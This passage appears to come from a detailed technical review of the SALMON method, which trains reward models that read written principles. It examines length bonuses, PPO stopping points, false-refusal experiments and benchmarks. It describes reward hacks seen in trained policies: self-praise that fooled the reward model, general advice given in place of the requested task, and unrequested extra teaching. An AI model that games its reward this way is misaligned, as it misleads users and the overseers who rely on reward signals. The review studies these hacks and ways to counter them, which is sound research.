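Sun and colleagues justify the length bonus by observing that users and well-aligned assistants tend to prefer longer answers, which often examine an issue more extensively. If the judge's labels are noisy and longer answers are better on average, rewarding length could correct some of the judge's mistakes. But a bonus based on token count rewards padding as much as extensive examination, so training encourages both. The bonus therefore builds in the failure that Gao and colleagues warned of, using length as their example. It also pushes the policy towards answers longer than those in the synthetic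 preferences, and the reward model's scores are less reliable for such answers. GPT-4, which graded Dromedary-2 on the chat benchmarks, also tends to prefer longer answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) later tried the reverse in *ODIN*, giving their reward model a separate output for length and discarding that output before reinforcement learning. This removed the correlation between reward and length and, they report, improved the resulting policy by a significant margin. They studied a different reward model, so their result does not prove that SALMON's bonus did harm. Sun and colleagues report no run with the bonus coefficient set to zero, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement from PPO came from the principles and how much from the bonus.

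The SALMON paper also does not explain why the length coefficient is negative for reasoning questions. One reward hack the researchers had observed was a policy that solved a mathematics problem and then added similar examples. A penalty on length would discourage this, but it would also discourage longer working. Later practice with reasoning models has gone the other way. A recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, allows 32,768 tokens per answer so that the model can reason at length. It uses rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, so a long answer with the wrong result gains nothing on accuracy. SALMON had no such check, which may have been a reason to keep its reasoning answers short.

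### PPO settings and the stopping point

Sun and colleagues used QLoRA with a rank of 64 so that the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model would all fit on one GPU. For a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, which has 67 million entries, QLoRA at this rank trains two thin matrices with about 1 million entries in total. The released file for Dromedary-2, *dromedary-2-70b-qlora-delta-v0*, contains everything that Self-Align and PPO changed and is 1.66 GB. At two bytes per number, that is about 830 million numbers, or 1.2% of the size of the base model. The Self-Align team recommends loading these numbers separately, because merging them into the base model's weights can worsen performance.

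Each PPO step used a batch of 576, which Sun and colleagues describe as two epochs of 288 answers. The learning rate peaked at 0.00002 and declined along a cosine curve. The KL coefficient stayed at 0.02 throughout, 20 times the value that Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic. A KL divergence of 100 would lower the reward by 2 points, less than the length bonus for an extra 600 tokens.

The run went through the training prompts twice, but Sun and colleagues "usually find the best results are achieved around 100-200 PPO steps". If each step used 576 different prompts from the full set of 157,500, one pass would take 273 steps and both passes 547. The best models would then have come from the first pass, after 37% to 73% of the prompts. The policy was still changing quickly then. If the learning rate followed a cosine curve to zero over 547 steps, it would be at 92% of its peak at step 100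 and 70% at step 200.

An early peak is what Gao and colleagues' curve would predict for a fixed reward model, but too high a learning rate could also make a policy deteriorate. Sun and colleagues publish no curve of quality against training steps that would help separate the two explanations. They also don't say how they chose the best results. If they compared versions on the benchmarks they later reported, rather than on other prompts, the reported scores would be somewhat inflated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Either way, they needed a measure of quality other than the reward model to know when to stop.

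The paper's appendix includes answers from before and after PPO, which it describes as cherry-picked. One question gives a number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and asks for the remainder when twice that number is divided by 4. Both versions of the model write the number as $10x + 4$ and double it to get $20x + 8$. Before PPO, the model uses the fact that $20x$ is divisible by 4 but gives the remainder as 8, which is impossible because a remainder must be smaller than the divisor. After PPO, it divides the whole expression by 4, gets $5x + 2$ with no remainder, and correctly answers 0.

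The later answer is also longer, although length lowers the reward on this kind of question. It has a sixth step that only repeats the setup and the result. This repetition takes up about 50 tokens and would have lowered the reward by roughly 0.1 points.

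## Whether new principles change what the model is rewarded for

Sun and colleagues write that adjusting the principles during reinforcement learning gives them "full control over the preferences" of the reward model, and so lets them influence the policy. For this to work, new principles have to change which answers the reward model scores highly, and training on those scores has to change how the policy answers. The paper has decent evidence for the first effect, though it falls well short of showing full control. The evidence for the second is only a handful of multiple-choice questions.

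### One reward model, two sets of principles

The reward model's test consisted of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. The harmlessness pairs come from conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behavior. The reward model gets a pair right if it gives the human choice the higher score. Sun and colleagues ran the test with helpful principles in the input and again with safety principles:

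| Reward model | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SALMON, helpful principles | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| SALMON, safety principles | 59.2% | 71.2% |
| SALMON, preference pretraining only | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2 helpfulness model | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA-2 safety model | 55.4% | 74.7% |

Changing the principles clearly changes which responses the reward model prefers. Replacing the helpfulness principles with safety ones, without changing the model's weights, lowers its accuracy on the helpfulness pairs by 12.9 points and raises it on the harmlessness pairs by 7.1. Meta trained two separate reward models to get a contrast of about this size. Its safety model scores 16.6 points lower than its helpfulness model on the helpfulness pairs and 3.7 points higher on the harmlessness pairs.

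After preference pretraining alone, when the reward model is given no principles, it already comes within a point of SALMON's best score on both test sets at once. Adding helpful principles gains 0.3 points on helpfulness and loses 6.2 on harmlessness. Adding safety principles gains 0.9 on harmlessness and loses 12.6 on helpfulness. So choosing principles mainly made the reward model worse at whatever they left out. This is useful to a developer who wants to prioritize one aim over the other, but not to one who wants better judgments of harm. The gains may also be noise, since an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about one point even with 2,000 test pairs.

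These pairs are also an easy test, because the reward model had already learned from 160,000 choices in the same collection during pretraining. (Meta's safety model had trained on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs too.) A high score here is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles principles that depart from those crowdworkers' tastes. The principles were also not all new. The only safety principle that the paper quotes for this test, against endorsing "risky activities", is part of the Ethical principle on which the reward model trained.

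If the principles fully controlled the reward model, helpful principles should make it ignore harm. On the harmlessness pairs, it would then often prefer the more harmful answer, since that may well be the one that does what the user asked. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model trained on Reddit votes and Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, agrees with the harmlessness labels 34.2% of the time. Dromedary-2 before PPO, when prompted to judge which answer is more helpful, agrees with them 44.2% of the time. SALMON's reward model still agrees 64.1% of the time under helpful principles, probably because pretraining taught it to penalize harm and the principles only partly override that. Many developers would welcome this remaining penalty on harm, but it means the principles don't fully control what the model rewards.

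A more direct measure would be the share of pairs in which the winner changes when the principles change, but Sun and colleagues do not report it. The accuracies show only that between 12.9% and 68.7% of the helpfulness pairs changed winner. The range is wide because changes from right to wrong can cancel changes from wrong to right. Sun and colleagues also do not report accuracy under negated principles, although the reward model was trained on them.

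The SALMON paper gives some examples of the reward model choosing between answers. For a few prompts, the reward model selected the highest-scoring of 64 answers sampled from Dromedary-2 before PPO, once each under helpful, harmless and honest principles. No policy training took place, so any difference between the selected answers comes from the principles. When the prompt asks for a hacking forum on the dark web, all three selected answers decline. The harmless one is a short refusal, the helpful one suggests lawful places to study cybersecurity, and the honest one explains that the model cannot search the dark web.

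One prompt asks for a review of a symphony concert. Under both the helpful and the harmless principles, the winning response is a glowing review of a concert that never happened. Under the honest principles, the winning response points out that an accurate review requires attending the concert, then lists the steps for writing one. The user gets no review, which illustrates how honesty principles can leave a task undone when none of them requires completing it. For an apology email to a customer, the three winning responses are nearly interchangeable. Sun and colleagues call these prompts cherry-picked, so the examples can't show how often the principles make a visible difference.

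### Steering a policy towards helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty

Sun and colleagues trained the LLaMA-2-70b base model with PPO under three different sets of principles to test whether the principles also change a policy. The helpful set was the fourteen principles from the Dromedary-2 run. They wrote eleven new principles for harmlessness, such as politely declining to help build a bomb, and eight for honesty, such as stating uncertainty openly. They used ShareGPT prompts and trained for 20 to 50 steps, compared with the 100 to 200 that usually gave the best results in the Dromedary-2 run.

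The sets overlap more than their names suggest. The helpful set also rewards harmlessness and honesty, because it includes Ethical, Honest and Accurate, Privacy Protection and Candor. Some of the new principles are also hard to apply to a single answer. One is that the AI should "continuously learn and adapt from feedback on harmful outputs", which can't be judged from any one answer.

The test was HHH Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-bench collection about which answer is more helpful, honest or harmless. Overall accuracy was 0.86 for the base model, 0.84 after training with helpful principles, 0.84 with harmless principles and 0.88 with honest principles. HHH Eval has only 221 questions, divided into four categories. The paper rounds its accuracies to two decimal places, but with so few questions in a category, each accuracy fits only one number of correct answers:

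| Category | Questions | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 59 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 54 |
| Harmless | 58 | 53 | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| Honest | 61 | 47 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Other | 43 | 38 | 33 | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 221 | 191 | 185 | 186 | 194 |

Compared with the base model, the run with helpful principles scored one question higher on helpfulness, the run with harmless principles one higher on harmlessness, and the run with honest principles two higher on honesty. These were the only intended improvements. The largest change was an unintended drop of five questions in the "other" category, which occurred with both the helpful and the harmless principles. The base model and the honest run differ by three questions in total, less than the standard error of about five on a total of this size.

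The pattern is in the expected direction. Each run scored highest in the category its principles targeted, though the helpful run only tied for first. The helpful and harmless runs differ by three questions in each of the two categories where they should differ. But randomly shuffling the labels on the three runs would produce the same pattern one time in six.

Sun and colleagues conclude that helpful and honest principles "can effectively improve the corresponding aspects" of the policy. They are more cautious about harmless principles, because the model trained with them still scored below ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat on harmlessness. They suggest that those two models had special safety training, or that their developers used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while SALMON used prompts from ShareGPT. Both explanations are reasonable, but the gap is only one question, with 55 correct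 answers against 54.

None of this shows that the principles failed to steer the policy. The base model already answered 53 of the 58 harmlessness questions correctly, so it could improve on only five. Sun and colleagues gave its high scores as their reason for skipping the SFT stage. In the test, the model also chooses between answers that someone else wrote, while PPO trains it to write its own. A policy could start to write much more cautious answers without changing many of its choices. Comparing the three runs' written answers would have been a better test, but the paper prints none of them.

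### The attempt to reduce false refusals

Heavily safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests, as LLaMA-2-Chat was known to do. The paper's introduction describes SALMON as "proven to be effective in reducing the false refusals" of such models through specific principles. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-Chat-70b for another 100 PPO steps with a reduced list of principles.

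SALMON removed the principles it classed as safety-related from its list of fourteen, leaving nine, rather than adding a principle against refusing. The five it removed were Ethical, Privacy Protection, Candor, Stand-Alone, and Honest and Accurate, so the change affected honesty as well as harmlessness. None of the remaining principles mentions refusals, but they might still discourage them indirectly, since a flat refusal is neither comprehensive nor educational.

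The only reported outcome is the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.88 to 6.95, with first answers rising from 7.04 to 7.17 and second answers falling from 6.73 to 6.72. Over 160 grades, an average increase of 0.07 is about 11 points in total. Replacing one refusal graded 1 with an answer graded 9 would add eight points, but so would slightly better wording that raised eight other answers, none of them refusals, by one point each. Sun and colleagues give no refusal rate, so the experiment cannot support the claim in the introduction. In the appendix they say only that the training "slightly improved the chatbot performance".

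A proper test also has to include dangerous requests, because a model that answers everything never refuses a harmless one. XSTest, which contains both dangerous prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, came out in August 2023, two months before the SALMON paper. Yu and colleagues used it in 2025 for a very similar experiment with RewardAnything, their reward model that takes principles as input. They wrote a single principle with several parts: refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and make any refusal gentle and offer an alternative. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 prompts, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward.

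The trained model refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B and still refused unsafe prompts at a high rate. More of its refusals offered a constructive alternative. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the same prompts with an ordinary reward model, chosen because it did especially well on safety benchmarks, and that version refused more safe prompts than the one trained with a written principle. The written principle therefore produced a small reduction in false refusals, as SALMON had said it could. But the reward model was different from SALMON's and much newer, so the result supports the general idea more than SALMON's version of it.

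### Principles the reward model has not seen

*SALMON* describes its reward model as able to follow arbitrary principles, and half the principles used in the Dromedary-2 run were new to the reward model. But the paper does not systematically test the model on unfamiliar principles. Yu and colleagues pointed out this gap in June 2025 and built a benchmark, RABench, to fill it.

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 of them for the benchmark. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow one of the principles. Four leading models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed it, and an algorithm found the ordering that most of the four agreed on. Two people checked every ranking, and the benchmark includes only the 1,002 that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806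 pairs.

RewardAnything's 81.9% on these pairs is close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%, though GPT-4.1 had helped produce the labels and RewardAnything was trained on labels made in much the same way. Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version of RewardAnything without any principles, which is a more informative comparison. It scored 67.4%, and an ordinary reward model, FsfairX, scored 71.4%. A reward model can therefore order about 70% of the pairs correctly from general quality alone, presumably because stronger models both write better and follow principles better. The 14.5-point gap between 67.4% and 81.9% is the evidence that RewardAnything uses its principles.

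Yu and colleagues used the hard part of RM-Bench to measure the benefit of stating priorities in a principle. This part pairs correct, concise answers with wrong answers that are more detailed and better formatted. RewardAnything was 82.5% accurate when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when it put correctness first and length second. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave the two equal weight. A principle that merely asked for accurate and detailed answers could do worse than the principle "Good responses are preferred."

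Yu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. But the wrong answers in these pairs are more detailed, so a reward model that prefers them under a principle favoring detail is partly following that principle. Either way, SALMON could have the same problem, because its unranked list of principles includes both accuracy and extensive detail.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, came closer to SALMON's design in September 2025. Their team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a 70-billion-parameter model that scores one answer under one principle without writing out any reasoning. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a principle $p$, the reward is

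$$r(x,y,p) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,p) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,p)$$

where "Yes" means that the answer satisfies the principle. They call it the first reward model of this fast, single-score kind to accept users' own principles, although SALMON's reward model had done so two years earlier.

The two differ most in where their labels come from. SALMON's came from a language model judging answers against ten principles. Wang and colleagues took written feedback on individual answers from more than 7,000 people and had DeepSeek-V3 extract principles from it, each with a yes or no, such as "accuracy of information: yes". They kept a principle only if everyone who commented on the same answer raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Merging those with the same meaning left 33,000, with 1,414 different wordings among them.

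Because language models had labeled RABench, Wang and colleagues built a second benchmark, PrincipleBench, with human labels. It has 487 pairs of answers in which all three annotators agreed that one answer met a criterion and the other did not. The seven criteria include clarity, relevance and the absence of repetition. The reward model that takes principles as input got 91.6% of the pairs right. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on preferences for similar prompts and answers, got 89.5% without being given any principle.

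The difference is ten pairs. The principle-reading model was ahead by four on repetition, three on relevance, three on missing information, two on clarity and one on using the right language. It was behind by two on accuracy and one on meeting the prompt's requirements. These numbers are small, but they make sense, because a principle can direct the reward model to look for repetition, while telling it to check for accuracy does not give it the knowledge to recognize a false statement. This is relevant to SALMON, whose principles for reinforcement learning include Honest and Accurate, Numerical Sensitive and Candor.

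RewardAnything scored only 73.5% on PrincipleBench, well below the ordinary reward model, partly because of how its answers were scored. It compares answers side by side, so Wang and colleagues gave it credit only if it chose correctly in both orders. Under that rule, random guessing would earn 25% instead of 50%. On another benchmark, its accuracy was 77.1% with the better answer first, 65.1% with the better answer second and 62.6% when it had to be right both times. Their own model scores each answer separately, so order cannot bias it. It had also trained on feedback from the same family of datasets as the PrincipleBench pairs, much as SALMON's reward model had trained on HH-RLHF. Even so, RewardAnything's success in following 50 unfamiliar principles on one benchmark evidently did not carry over to another with different prompts and human labels.

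Setting these results beside SALMON's shows how much each reward model gained from reading a suitable principle:

| Test | Without principles | With principles | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMON, helpfulness pairs | 71.8% | 72.1% | 1% |
| SALMON, harmlessness pairs | 70.3% | 71.2% | 3% |
| RewardAnything, RABench | 67.4% | 81.9% | 44% |
| Wang and colleagues, PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | 20% |

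The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models without principles also differ in their training. RABench stands out because it was designed so that the principle often decides which answer should win. In the other three tests, the answer favored by the principle is usually better even without it, so a reward model can score well without using the principle. A stricter benchmark would use each pair twice, with principles that favor opposite answers.

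Wang and colleagues came close to that in one experiment, by changing only the principle for the same model. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a reward model can recognize the correct answer, their model scored 76.3% when they chose a principle to suit each category of question and 70.9% when they used "accuracy of information" throughout. On RM-Bench, the same change lowered the score from 83.6% to 81.9%. So the wording of the principle affects the scores, even on tests that are mainly about correctness.

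They also used a slower version of the reward model, which reasons before it answers, to train Qwen3-32B. As in SALMON, the policy never saw the principles. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This is a much larger effect on a policy than anything in SALMON's steering experiments, but the slower reward model both read principles and reasoned at length, while the Bradley-Terry model did neither, so the gain can't be attributed to the principles alone. The policy became a better assistant in general, but the experiment doesn't show that a different list of principles would have produced a different assistant.

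### Who should write the principles

Even a reward model that follows its principles faithfully will only be as good as the principles themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested how much the choice of principles matters. Working mainly at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, they had GPT-4o write principles for each test question and then score the answers, four times per question. They kept the principles that had led to the right scores. Then they tested GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model from Google, with no principles, with principles that each model had written for itself, and with the filtered ones:

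| Model and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Chat Hard consists of difficult comparisons between chat answers, and IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help, while filtered ones help significantly. Their conclusion about self-written principles holds in three of the four rows, but Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own principles.

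The second half is harder to interpret because the filter used the correct answers to the test questions. A principle could pass the filter because it was sound or because it happened to favor the correct answer. For example, "prefer brevity" passes if the correct answer is also the shorter one. The experiment therefore shows that helpful principles exist for many questions, but not how to find them when the correct answer is unknown. Even with the correct answers used for filtering, GPT-4o gained less than two points.

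Liu and colleagues then trained a model to write better principles, rewarding it when its final scores identified the best answer. The resulting reward model averaged 69.9 across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5 without the step of writing principles. This 2.4-point gain is better evidence that well-chosen principles help, because it does not depend on knowing the answers at test time.

Sun and colleagues wrote SALMON's principles by hand and did not measure which ones improved the answers. They could have checked each principle against a small set of human choices and dropped those that made the reward model less accurate. This would have taken little effort, but it would have brought back a little of the human preference labeling that SALMON was meant to replace.

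### The availability of SALMON's reward model

None of these three later papers tested SALMON's reward model, although it would have been an obvious baseline for both new benchmarks. Yu and colleagues seem to have been wrong to call its weights unavailable, since the Hugging Face upload is about 20 months older than *RewardAnything*. The repository, under the username zhiqings, has a public folder for the QLoRA adapter weights and carries Meta's Llama 2 license.

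The upload is easy to miss because the release announcement on GitHub is for the weights of Dromedary-2. Yu and colleagues also called the synthetic training data unavailable, and that appears to be correct. Sun's Hugging Face page lists four datasets, two for the Dromedary models and two for a separate project on models that read images, and none has a name that identifies it as SALMON's synthetic preferences. Anyone who wanted to retrain the reward model would probably have to regenerate those preferences with the published code.

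## Three reward hacks and the principles written to stop them

Because SALMON's reward model takes instructions as input, a developer who finds the policy exploiting it can add another instruction. Sun and colleagues did this for three reward hacks, which they found by inspecting their policies' answers by hand. They described each problem in words and wrote an intervention principle against it. They call these interventions "markedly effective" and present them as a substitute for the new human comparisons that Meta and Anthropic kept collecting. One direct test confirms that such a principle can make the reward model penalize a hack it used to reward, but the evidence that the policy's answers improved is much weaker.

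### General advice, self-praise and surplus teaching

When asked to solve a problem, the policy often gave general advice about solving it instead. For example, if a user asked for a weekly budget for a household on a fixed income, the policy might recommend tracking expenses and building an emergency fund but never provide a budget. A real example is the list of steps that won under honest principles when the prompt asked for a concert review, although that list did not come from PPO training.

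The list of principles for reinforcement learning may have made this more likely. It omits Concise and Specific, the two labeling principles that require an answer to address the task, and none of its fourteen principles plainly requires the policy to do what the user asked. A page of sensible budgeting tips can be accurate, ethical, educational and fluent. It also fits Analytical Structure, which favors a summary followed by numerous key points.

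The policy also began praising its own answers, often at the end. A closing line about how helpful and accurate the answer was gives the user no information, but it fits any answer on any subject. PPO can therefore raise the reward on almost every prompt by making one stock phrase more likely.

The remaining habit was teaching more than the user asked for, such as adding similar examples after solving a mathematics problem. After solving the remainder problem quoted earlier, for instance, a policy with this habit might correctly add that a number with a remainder of 3 when divided by 10 gives a remainder of 2 when doubled and divided by 4.

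Only self-praise is clearly a flaw in the reward model, since no principle calls for it. Surplus teaching is close to what the training rewarded. The Educational and Engaging principle requires answers to educate, the Comprehensive principle requires extensive detail, and an extra 150-token example in an answer to a general question adds a length bonus of 0.73. A principle against surplus teaching therefore corrects the other principles and the length bonus at least as much as it corrects the reward model.

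### Adding a prohibition to a fixed reward model

Take the compost question again, and suppose the policy writes two answers that differ only in a closing line of praise. The reward model might give 1.2 to the plain answer and 2.0 to the praised one, in which case PPO makes the praise more likely. The developer then adds a sentence to the reward model's input. The one that Sun and colleagues quote is "The AI should avoid commenting its own response". With this extra line to read, the same network might give the plain answer 1.1 and the praised one 0.6, and PPO makes the praise less likely. Writing $y$ for the plain answer, $y^+$ for the praised one and $q$ for the new principle, the intervention works if

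$$r(x, y^+, P) > r(x, y, P) \quad \text{but} \quad r(x, y^+, P \cup \{q\}) < r(x, y, P \cup \{q\})$$

The developer only has to edit the principles given to the reward model, then continue or restart the policy's training. Nobody has to compare answers or retrain the reward model. The method depends on the reward model correctly applying a prohibition it wasn't trained on, which Sun and colleagues hoped to achieve by including negated principles in its training.

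A new principle should also work better on a habit that is still occasional, because PPO learns from differences between answers. If every answer ended in praise, the principle would lower all the scores by a similar amount, and normalizing the advantages across the batch would remove most of that change. The policy would learn little from the principle until it happened to write some answers without the praise. Restarting from the original policy would avoid this problem.

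### The self-praise test

To test the reward model directly, Sun and colleagues took pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and added 26 words of praise. The praise begins "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and calls the response helpful, natural, accurate, safe, detailed and specific. They measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer crowdworkers had preferred.

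The SALMON paper doesn't state which answer in each pair received the self-praise, but it must have been the worse one. The reward model's accuracy was 17.3% with helpful principles in its input and 89.8% with intervention principles. If both answers had received the praise, its effects would mostly have cancelled out, and accuracy would not have fallen far below 50%. If only the better answer had received it, these results would mean that the reward model normally penalizes self-praise and that a principle against self-comment makes it reward self-praise. Both results make sense if the praise was on the worse answer, because the reward model would then normally reward self-praise and penalize it when a principle prohibits it.

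| Model | Original pairs | Praise on the worse answer | Estimated effect of the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, preference pretraining only | 71.8% | 56.3% | +0.42 |
| Finished reward model, helpful principles | 72.1% | 17.3% | +1.53 |
| Finished reward model, safety principles | 59.2% | 15.0% | +1.27 |
| Finished reward model, intervention principles | 69.8% | 89.8% | −0.75 |
| Dromedary-2 before PPO, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4% | 20.0% | +1.32 |
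| Dromedary-2 before PPO, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2% | 19.1% | +1.32 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two accuracies. It assumes that the better answer's lead over the worse one varies from pair to pair along a bell curve, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the praise adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to any answer's score. Then

$$\text{accuracy on original pairs} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy with praise} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \delta}{s}\right)$$

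where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The column gives $\delta/s$, the effect of the praise in standard deviations.

With helpful principles, the finished reward model chose the worse answer in 82.7% of the pairs. The praise overturned at least three quarters of the judgments that the model would otherwise have got right. By the estimate above, the better answer led by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, while the 26 words of self-praise had an effect of 1.53 standard deviations, 2.6 times as large.

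Most of this weakness appeared when the reward model was trained on the synthetic preferences. After preference pretraining alone, the praise raised the reward by only 0.42 standard deviations, and the model still chose correctly slightly more than half the time. This weakens the case for SALMON, because training on the synthetic preferences had barely improved the model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

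The reward model may have learned this weakness from the synthetic preference labels it was trained on. Dromedary-2 before PPO produced those labels, and it did about as badly on the praised pairs, choosing correctly 20.0% of the time when asked for the more helpful answer. But the reward model could have learned the weakness directly from the labels only if some of the labeled answers contained self-praise or something like it, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

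The input format may also be a cause. The input ends with the unfinished sentence "The quality of the output is", so an answer that praises itself supplies a favorable ending. The praise also uses several words from the principles, such as "natural", "accurate" and "specific", and a reward model that has learned to check answers against a list could be matching words. Running the finished reward model on the same pairs with no principles in its input would help separate these explanations. If accuracy stayed near 17%, the principles in the input could not be the cause.

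### Why 89.8% is too high

With intervention principles, a reward model that ignored the praise would score 69.8%, its accuracy on the original pairs. The actual score was 89.8%. The extra 20 points must come from detecting the praise and marking down whichever answer contains it, not from better judgment of the answers, which are otherwise the same. Since the praise was always on the worse answer, this corrected at least two thirds of the reward model's ordinary mistakes.

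A penalty stops a reward hack better than a neutral score does. If self-praise had no effect on the reward, training would not encourage the policy to add it, but would also do little to remove it. Penalizing self-praise trains the policy to drop it.

If the praise were on the better answer instead and the penalty stayed at 0.75 standard deviations, accuracy would drop to about 41%, so the reward model would usually choose the worse answer. That may be acceptable for empty praise, but the principle as written covers much more, including useful comments on the response such as "This estimate is rough, because I don't know your income." Under one of the honesty principles from the steering experiment, the AI should admit mistakes in its own responses, which it can hardly do without commenting on them. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the prohibition also lowers the scores of answers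 with caveats or corrections.

It also matters how often the reward model sees the prohibition during training. The effects in the table are +1.53 with helpful principles and −0.75 with intervention principles. If the spread of scores is similar in the two cases, self-praise stops paying on average only when the prohibition is in more than two thirds of the inputs:

$$1.53\,(1 - f) - 0.75\,f < 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad f > \frac{1.53}{1.53 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

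The paper's input format has a separate place for intervention principles, ahead of the predefined ones, which suggests that they were in every input. If the training program had instead drawn the prohibition on self-praise at random with the other principles, it would have appeared in only about a fifth of the inputs, and self-praise would still have increased the model's reward overall.

Even so, the test does not reproduce the conditions of the training run. Sun and colleagues mention only intervention principles in its input, while during PPO the prohibition appeared alongside three principles about other things. The reward model had been trained on labels that a single principle could decide, so Comprehensive, rather than the prohibition, might decide a given comparison. The test also used one fixed passage of praise. A policy in training can produce many others, including subtler ones,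 and learn to repeat those that the reward model fails to penalize.

The SALMON paper reports scores for LLaMA-2-Chat's two reward models on the ordinary test pairs, but not on the pairs with self-praise added. Of the results the paper lacks, these would be the most useful for judging whether intervention principles can replace human comparisons. If fresh comparisons had made Meta's models resistant to self-praise, that would be a reason to collect them, whereas it would count against collecting them if the models had failed as badly as SALMON's.

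### The missing counts from the policy

The claim that the principles are "markedly effective" is about training, but the self-praise test involves no training. To support the claim, Sun and colleagues would need to run PPO twice from the same starting point, with and without the three intervention principles, and count how many answers to a fixed set of prompts contained each hack. They report neither a run without the principles nor the rate of any hack before and after. They also report no test for general advice or surplus teaching, even of the reward model alone.

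A count would also have to separate the effect of the principles from that of the rest of the reward. If surplus examples became rarer on mathematics problems, either the intervention principle or the length penalty, which subtracts 0.29 for an extra 150 tokens, could be the cause. On general questions, the length bonus favors longer responses, so the intervention principle would have to overcome it.

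The paper's appendix prints four answers from after PPO, one of them cut short, which allow a small check on the principles. None contains self-praise. The answer about remainders repeats its result but adds no second example. Unrequested teaching seems to have persisted in the other subjects. One prompt was about what superposition is in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. Before PPO, the model explained the two ideas and their connection in two paragraphs. After PPO, it added a section on applications in computing, cryptography and communication, which were not in the prompt. Another prompt was about how GDP, inflation and unemployment are correlated and how government policy affects them. The model started with the correlation before PPO, but afterward it defined all three terms first.

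Some users would welcome the additions, and Sun and colleagues evidently did, since they chose these samples to showcase the trained model. Four selected answers can't establish how often the model makes such additions, but they show how hard it is to distinguish excess teaching from thoroughness. The reward model has to make the same distinction, because one of its principles favors extensive detail and another discourages excess teaching.

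### Over-optimization and the early stop

Intervention principles were not the only protection against reward hacking in the Dromedary-2 run, because the best models came after only 100 to 200 PPO steps. Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold score suggests that this early stopping point may have mattered a good deal. If $d^*$ is the distance from the starting point at which quality peaks, their formula no longer needs its fitted constants:

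$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = \frac{d}{d^*}\left(1 - \log \frac{d}{d^*}\right)$$

A policy that stops at half the ideal distance gets 85% of the possible improvement. At twice the ideal distance it keeps 61%, and at 2.7 times it keeps none. So a developer who doesn't know the ideal distance is better off stopping too early than too late.

An intervention principle blocks one way of raising the score without raising quality. The curve reflects the combined effect of all such ways, including those nobody has noticed, and stopping early limits them all. Stopping early was still best with the three principles in place, which suggests they may not have dealt with reward hacking in general. If they had, the policy would probably have kept improving for longer than part of one pass through the prompts. This is weak evidence, because a badly chosen learning rate could also explain an early peak, and Gao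 and colleagues fitted their formula to reward models that were not given principles.

There is a more specific reason to doubt that a few sentences could protect SALMON's reward model everywhere. Models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss are prone to over-optimization and generalize poorly to new inputs, according to Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trace the problem mainly to the vectors inside the network, whose lengths become too widely spread. In SALMON the score is a linear function of the last token's vector $h$, so, leaving aside any constant term,

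$$r = w \cdot h = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $w$ holds the scoring layer's weights and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. An unusual answer can therefore get an extreme score just because its vector is long. Whether this happened in SALMON is unknown, but if it did, a prohibition would help only with the kinds of answers it describes.

### One sentence or another round of labels

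The main argument for intervention principles is cost, and it is a strong one. Meta's weekly batches averaged roughly 100,000 comparisons each, whereas a one-sentence principle takes a minute to write. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* likewise cites the expense of adding or relabeling data whenever the desired behavior changes, and describes a system built on written rules.

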